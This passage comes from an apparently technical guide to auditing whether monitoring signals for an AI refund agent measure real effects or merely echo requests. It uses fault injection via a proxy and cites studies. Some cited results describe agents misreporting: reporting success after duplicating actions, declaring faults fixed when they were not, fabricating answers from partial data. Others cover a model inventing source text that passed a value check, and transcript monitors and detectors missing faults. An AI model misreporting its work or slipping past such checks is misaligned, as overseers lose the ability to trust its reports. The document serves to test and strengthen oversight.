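Kubernetes also gives each version of the `spec` a number, called the `generation`. An observation can carry an `observedGeneration`, the number of the version it refers to. In an example from Kubernetes' *Condition*, the object is at generation 12 but the observation is from generation 9, so the observation is out of date.

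The shop could store refunds in the same way. Suppose the agent first asks for a total refund of $100 on order 8841, and a program that reads the processor's ledger confirms it. The agent then raises the total to $120 to include delivery.

| Field | Value | Who may write it |
|---|---|---|
| `spec.refundTotal` | $120 | The agent |
| `generation` | 2 | The shop's database, after each change to the `spec` |
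| `status.refundTotal` | $100 | The ledger reader |
| `status.succeeded` | True | The ledger reader |
| `status.observedGeneration` | 1 | The ledger reader |

A dashboard that read only `status.succeeded` would show the refund as complete. But the two generation numbers differ, which means "True" refers to the earlier request, so the dashboard should show "unknown" until the ledger reader checks again.

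In Kubernetes, a condition such as "Ready" can be true, false or unknown, and a missing condition counts as unknown. Jeon points out that SDMX, a standard for exchanging official statistics, instead lets users assume that a value with no status is normal. The Kubernetes default is safer for monitoring, because refunds stay unconfirmed if the ledger reader crashes.

A figure's name can also mislead. The Kubernetes conventions recommend naming a condition after an observed state, such as "Succeeded", rather than a transition, such as "Deploying". The shop could rename "refunds completed" to "refund calls accepted" and "amount refunded" to "amount requested", and keep the word "refunded" for figures from the ledger. The renamed figures would still be echoes, but their names would no longer be misleading.

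A field's name does not prove where its value came from. Kubernetes once required `status` to contain only observations, but the project loosened this rule after the proposal *Clarify or remove the "status is only observations" rule*. The `status` can now also hold the results of allocations the system makes in response to the `spec`. Automated checks help enforce the distinction between `spec` and `status`, according to Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2026). But if the shop's ledger reader copied the processor's "ok" into `status.succeeded`, the field would be an echo despite its name, and an auditor would have to read the code to find out.

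### What reading the code can miss

Reading code does not always reveal how it behaves. Jeon wrote a program to scan files for identifying details and read its code several times while adjusting it, but only running it revealed that it reported a pass after scanning nothing. The release gate had the same fault. Jeon explains that the defect was a missing comparison, which is harder to notice than a wrong line.

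Another of Jeon's checks was supposed to run before every change to a repository. Its file was in place and executable, but nobody had set the version-control program to look there, so the check had never run in that copy of the repository. An auditor who read only the file would have labelled the check as working.

LiteLLM's code read the configured cache lifetime and stored it, but one part of the cache altered arguments it shared with another part, which then wrote its entries with the wrong lifetime. An auditor would have to follow both parts at once to spot this. The program in use may also differ from the one in the repository, as the live table with eight columns did.

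Outside services are even harder to audit because the auditor usually has only their documentation. The shop can read the query that its nightly job sends to the processor, but not the code that answers it. If the processor's API ignored a filter it didn't recognize, as many of the research APIs that Dip and colleagues surveyed did, the query would look correct on paper but return the wrong refunds. "Ledger matches" is a measurement only if the processor's lookup works as documented. The auditor should mark every label that depends on documentation alone, so that those can be tested first by making a refund fail on purpose.

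## Auditing by experiment: making actions fail on purpose

A desk audit predicts what each monitoring figure would show if a refund silently failed. A live audit uses fault injection, in which an engineer deliberately makes an action such as the refund fail, or a reply go wrong, and records which signals change. This can settle labels that the desk audit left as "unknown" and test those that rest on documentation alone.

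For the shop's refund pipeline, the steps are:

1. Build a copy of the pipeline in which a failed refund harms nobody.
2. Secure a reference reading of the test ledger, by a route that none of the audited signals uses.
3. Choose the faults from what can go wrong between the agent and the ledger.
4. Write down what each signal must show to count as right.
5. Run the faults in random order, mixed with ordinary refunds.
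6. Compare each signal with the reference reading, run by run.

### A copy in which refunds can fail

The copy needs the same harness, dashboard code and database queries as the live pipeline, because any of them may contain the flaw the audit is meant to find. Only the customers, accounts and money should be fake. Many payment companies offer a sandbox for this purpose. Stripe's *Testing* describes one that is isolated from the live account, moves no funds, and accepts test cards that produce declines, disputes and refunds.

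But a sandbox's built-in failures may be no use for this audit. Volt's *Testing refunds* says that in the payment company's sandbox, a refund of 1,177 minor units (such as cents) fails and any other amount succeeds. Tyro's *Testing and Scenarios* describes a sandbox that also chooses its reply from the requested amount. If the amount decides the outcome, identical requests always lead to the same state. Such a sandbox can test whether the shop's software handles a failed refund, but it can't distinguish an echo from a measurement.

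The engineer can solve this by putting a proxy, a small program that relays messages, between the harness and the sandbox. The proxy can forward a request for $120 in one run and discard the same request in the next, returning "ok" both times.

The two replies have to match in every detail. If the proxy answers in 5 milliseconds when it discards a request and in 300 when it forwards one, response times will seem to detect lost refunds reliably. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested for such leaks in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for testing agents. LIMBO's timeouts are identical byte for byte whether or not the requested action took effect. The agents' first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of matched pairs of runs that differed only in this hidden outcome, compared with 82% of pairs with the same outcome, so there was no sign that agents could tell the outcomes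 apart.

### Four basic faults

The next table shows four faults on order 8841. "Echo" here means a signal that copies the agent's request.

| Fault | Agent requests | Ledger holds | Echo shows | Measurement shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool replies "ok" and does nothing | $120 | No refund | $120 | No refund |
| The refund takes effect but the reply is lost | $120 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Someone makes a refund without a request | Nothing | $120 | Nothing | $120 |
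| The refund takes effect with the wrong amount | $120 | $12 | $120 | $12 |

The proxy produces the first fault by returning a success reply without forwarding the request, and the second by forwarding the request and discarding the reply. A script with its own login makes the unrequested refund directly in the sandbox. The proxy produces the wrong amount by changing $120 to $12 in the outgoing request and changing $12 back to $120 in the reply.

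When the reply is lost, an echo of the request and a measurement agree, but this fault still identifies signals that copy the reply. Those signals show a timeout or an error even though the customer has her money. In the other three rows, they look the same as copies of the request.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a fault of the first kind on simulated airline bookings, blocking a change to a reservation but keeping the tool's reply of "success". The agent relied on the false reply in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of these 101 runs, the unchanged reservation appeared in the transcript before the agent first relied on the reply. In 27 it appeared only afterwards, and in 57 it never appeared.

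This timing matters for monitors that grade transcripts. Across the study's four faults, an adapted version of AgentRx, a tool that diagnoses failures from transcripts, found 93% of the cases in which contrary evidence arrived before the agent used the false information, but only 9% of those in which no such evidence ever appeared. It also raised false alarms on 8 of 39 clean runs. A program that checked only the format of the replies flagged none of the 120 faulty runs, because every false reply was well formed.

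The unrequested refund tests for changes nobody asked for, which success checks often leave out. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes checks that looked only for the requested record, so an agent that created two problem records for a single request still passed. On tasks that asked only for information, agents working from a command line made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 cases.

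Partial effects are important because they look plausible. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injected nine kinds of fault into tools that worked on real files, databases and a local web server. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs when they received partial data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

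The list should also include faults that produce no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Logs can reveal even fewer faults. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) uses 1,615 injected faults per model to test services written by coding agents. At most 14% of the faults left a log entry specific to the fault, and these were mainly faults that raised explicit errors.

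Each fault also has variants that differ in timing. In one of Li's variants, a request times out but takes effect 90 seconds later. Agents that checked during the delay found nothing and tried again, and the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a program restored a database fault about once a second so that no repair could last. Eleven of 17 agents reported the fault resolved, each after a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. The benchmark's checks of the final state rejected all 11 reports. A monitor that reads the state only once can make the same mistake.

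### Confirming that the fault happened

Planned faults sometimes have no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that the fault targeted. In another 84 runs, the partial-data fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the tool returned only one row, which the fault couldn't shorten. Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in their results, so the rate of wrong answers after a real loss of data is probably higher than 38.3%.

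Suppose the shop's auditor plans 60 lost refunds, but 15 of them reach the ledger because of a bug in the proxy. A perfect signal will show those 15 as refunded, and the auditor will conclude that the signal misses a quarter of all failures. To prevent this, the proxy should write a receipt for every fault it injects, and the reference reading should confirm the resulting state. The pipeline should not have access to either record.

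In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) had a good reference measurement from a separate database that recorded each effect at its target. But the first lost-reply trials had no receipts showing whether the reply had been dropped or only delayed, so Xu had to run another set. Before collecting data, Kraishan checked on every task that the injection layer fired each fault exactly once and that ordinary runs contained none. Even so, faults that depended on the agent calling a particular tool fired in only about 70% to 75% of runs, and Kraishan excluded the runs where they did not fire.

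The auditor also has to wait long enough before taking the reference reading. Li lets every request still in progress finish before grading a run. If a refund takes 90 seconds to reach the ledger and the auditor reads the ledger after 30, the auditor will record the refund as lost and mark accurate signals as wrong.

### Fixing the scoring rule first

The scoring rule should exist before the first run, because an auditor who has seen the results can easily decide that an ambiguous signal was a warning. For the shop, the rule might be:

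- A run is bad if, five minutes after the request, the test ledger differs from what the agent asked for. If the agent asked for nothing, any refund makes the run bad.
- A signal raises an alarm if it shows that the ledger differs from the request. For a count of refunds, this means failing to rise by one after a request.
- An alarm in a bad run is a detection, and an alarm in any other run is a false alarm.
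- A signal that gives no answer goes in a separate column.

If only the reply is lost, the customer still has her $120, so the run is not bad under this rule, and an alarm in it is a false alarm.

Recording missing answers in a separate column can change the verdict on a system. One configuration Xu tested never checked the target after a crash. It left the outcome unresolved in all 100 runs where the crash came just after the action took effect, even though it produced no duplicate effects. Xu had saved the analysis plan in a code repository before the runs, and analysed the later lost-reply trials separately.

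The experiment also needs ordinary refunds with no injected fault. The model that scored Kraishan's transcripts was not told which runs contained faults, and it flagged agents as reporting a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free ones. Some of those problems were real errors from the simulated services. Without this baseline, the 58.8% rate for wrong values would make detection look much better than it was.

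### Results for the refund pipeline

Suppose the auditor runs each of the four faults 60 times and adds 300 ordinary refunds, making 540 runs in total. The agent may call `issue_refund` only once per run, because a retry after a lost reply could create a second refund and turn a good run into a bad one. After each run, the auditor starts the nightly job by hand so that every figure is up to date. The alarm counts that follow are invented.

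| Signal | No effect (60) | No request (60) | Wrong amount (60) | Lost reply (60) | Ordinary (300) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 0% | 11% |
| "Refunds completed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| "Refunds settled" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| "Ledger matches" | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 33% | 1% |
| Full ledger check | 60 | 60 | 58 | 0 | 3 | 99% | 1% |

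The detection rate is the share of the 180 bad runs that raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other 360 runs that did.

"Refunds completed" raised 60 alarms, all false, which is consistent with it counting success replies. The accounting plug-in's figure, "refunds settled", gave the same result in all 540 runs. The desk audit had to label this figure "unknown", but the auditor now has good evidence that it copies the harness's log or at least draws on the same replies.

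"Ledger matches" depends on the ledger, as labeled, but it tests only whether a refund exists for each logged call, so it missed every wrong amount and every refund without a request. Its detection rate was 33% because the auditor ran the three harmful faults equally often. If nearly all real failures were lost refunds, it would catch nearly all of them, so the detection rate for each fault is more useful than the overall rate.

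The full check lists every refund in the ledger and compares each one with the agent's requests and the postcondition. Its two misses were refunds of $119.60, which the check rounded to $120. The auditor found the rounding error only because the proxy used many different wrong amounts instead of $12 every time. The three false alarms came from ordinary refunds that reached the ledger after the five-minute deadline.

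Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often refunds fail. If 50 of 1,000 refunds fail, the full check will raise about 50 true alarms and ten false ones. If only one fails, nearly all the alarms will be false. The experiment can't measure the real failure rate, because the auditor decided how many refunds would fail.

Limiting the agent to one call also hides its tendency to retry, so retrying needs a separate test. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action.

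### How many faults are enough

The full check caught all 60 lost refunds, but a check that misses a few could also do that by luck. If its true miss rate is m and the runs are independent, the chance that it catches all n faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60 this gives 4.9%, and for n = 300 it gives 1.0%. The result is approximately 3/n. If the shop loses 50 refunds a month, a miss rate of 5% would leave two or three of them unnoticed.

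Any misses raise the upper limit on the true miss rate. The full check missed two of 60 wrong amounts, or 3%, but its true miss rate for such faults could be as high as 10%.

The calculation applies only to the kind of fault tested, and only if the runs are independent. Sending the same request through the same deterministic code 60 times gives barely more information than sending it once, so the auditor should vary the orders, amounts, currencies, payment cards and times of day.

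### A detector that caught every planted fault

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, show how a perfect detection rate can mean little. They built agents at the chip maker Infineon that extract specifications from datasheets, the documents that describe electronic components. While choosing a model, they found one that gave the right values without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to enforce the answer's format had stopped the model from calling tools, so it answered without them and invented the source text. These runs passed a check of the values alone.

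They then wrote a detector with two rules for runs whose extracted value is correct. The first flags runs in which the agent never called a tool for navigating the datasheet. The second flags runs in which the agent navigated the datasheet but never took a second look with text search or table extraction.

To test the detector, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 claims, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools. They gave every run a correct final value, so that only the process was faulty. The detector flagged all 50 runs, while the check of the values flagged none.

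The detector caught all 50 planted faults, but those faults removed exactly the tools that its rules look for. Ye and Lin acknowledge that it caught them "by construction". The result shows that the code carries out its rules. The sample-size formula would give a maximum miss rate of 6%, but that figure would not apply to other faults.

Two further tests left the tools in place but changed what they returned. In one, every tool returned empty content, and in the other, the tools returned a different component's datasheet. Only eight of the 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1 produced an answer, and all eight were wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet contained. In one of these, Claude copied a row about a motor driver and gave it as the operating temperature of a light sensor. The other two answers came from the model's memory.

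Neither rule can separate such a run from a good one, because both depend only on which tools the agent called. The researchers also checked whether the quoted source text appeared in the right datasheet. This check flagged all 11 decoy runs that contained a quotation, but in five of those runs the agent had declined to answer, so the check could not distinguish a wrong answer from a sensible refusal.

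The detector's record on ordinary runs is better evidence. It raised no alarm in 207 such runs with correct values. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 1.4%. But they were repeated tests of 74 combinations of model and claim, and counting each combination once raises the bound to 4.0%. Counting each of the 25 claims once raises it to about 11%.

At the shop, whoever writes the faults should not start from the detector's rules. A colleague who has never read the monitoring code could draw up the list from past incidents, support tickets and the steps between the agent and the ledger. Dip and colleagues did something similar when they wrote six new faults after finishing SilentGuard, and those faults exposed wrong counts that SilentGuard released.

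The auditor should also test the detector in use. Infineon's live service does not include the second rule, and it has two others that the experiment never tested.

### Adding a random change to a command

Control engineers can test a sensor while a system keeps running. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) considers an attacker who records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation, then replays them to the operators while sending the plant harmful commands. The recording looks genuine because a plant in steady operation produces much the same readings every hour.

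The defence is to add a small random signal to each command and look for its effect in the readings. Suppose a controller heats a tank. At step k it adds a random amount dₖ, with mean zero and variance σ², to the heating command. In a simplified version, let yₖ be the difference between the temperature reading and the value expected without the addition. If the sensor is live,

yₖ = g dₖ + noise,

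where g is the effect of the command on the temperature. The average of dₖyₖ over many steps then approaches gσ². A recording made earlier cannot contain the new random amounts, so its average approaches zero.

The random signal, which engineers call a physical watermark, also makes the temperature vary slightly more. A stronger watermark exposes a recording sooner but disturbs the plant more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and gives a procedure for finding the best signal when the system's parameters are unknown.

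The shop could use the same idea by giving its test refunds random amounts, such as $7.43 and $3.18. A ledger query that returns yesterday's cached data would not contain these amounts, but the harness's log would, because it copies each amount from the request. Random commands therefore expose replayed or outdated data but not echoes. The light at Three Mile Island would have matched every command in a random series, because it showed whether the solenoid had power.

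A random change exposes an echo only if it reaches the ledger without appearing in the request. The proxy can change $120 to $118.37 on the way out and restore $120 in the reply. A figure that shows $118.37 must depend on the ledger, because that number appears nowhere else in the pipeline. A script that makes refunds of random amounts without any request works equally well.

### Services the shop cannot break

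The shop cannot make the real processor accept a refund and lose it, but the proxy can imitate this by returning "ok" to the agent without forwarding the request, so the ledger has no entry. The imitation is imperfect because a refund that the processor really lost might leave a record marked "pending", whereas a request that never arrived leaves nothing. The auditor should therefore also look at real failures. For each refund that the processor's records show as failed, the auditor can check what the dashboard showed that day.

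Some features work only in production. Volt's sandbox cannot test the digital signature on a refund request, so Volt suggests making a small real payment and refunding it. The shop could buy something from itself with a company card, putting only its own money at risk.

According to Stripe, the credit for such a refund appears on the card statement after roughly five to ten business days, but a refund made soon after the payment may appear as a reversal, in which case the original charge disappears and no separate credit arrives. An auditor who looks only for a credit would wrongly record that refund as missing.

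### Keeping faults away from customers

*Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of methods for recovering from failures, recommends injecting faults to test whether alerts work, and advises engineers to start with a narrow "blast radius" and a way to roll back. In the shop, the proxy should therefore alter only requests for a short list of test orders and forward everything else unchanged. Each fault should expire after a few minutes, even if the program that started it has crashed. The proxy should also limit the number and total value of refunds and have a switch that turns off all faults at once.

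Agents need extra precautions because they may react unexpectedly to a failure. An agent whose refund times out might email the customer or try another tool, much as Ash reset its mail account when it could not delete a message. The test copy should therefore contain no live passwords or real email addresses, and its network should have no route to the live processor. Afterwards, the auditor should compare the live ledger with a list of the planned test refunds to confirm that nothing else changed. The accounts department should leave those refunds out of its totals.

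### When to repeat the audit

The results apply to the versions tested. A new model may change only the agent's report, and a new version of the processor's API may change only the ledger check. The shop should rerun the relevant faults after any change to the model, harness, tools, queries or outside services.

During Ye and Lin's study, an update meant to make a hosted model more reliable came without warning and broke the model's tool calls whenever the tool's description was long. The model repeated a fragment of a tool call until it reached its output limit. Every request still returned status code 200, so a dashboard of status codes would have shown no change.

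A small scheduled test can catch such changes between full audits. Each night, the shop could send one ordinary refund and one lost refund through the test copy, and alert an engineer if the ledger check gives the wrong result for either. This would reveal a complete breakdown within a day, but not a modest rise in the miss rate. After 60 nights without a miss, the rate could still be as high as about 5%, and that limit holds only if nothing in the pipeline changed during those nights.
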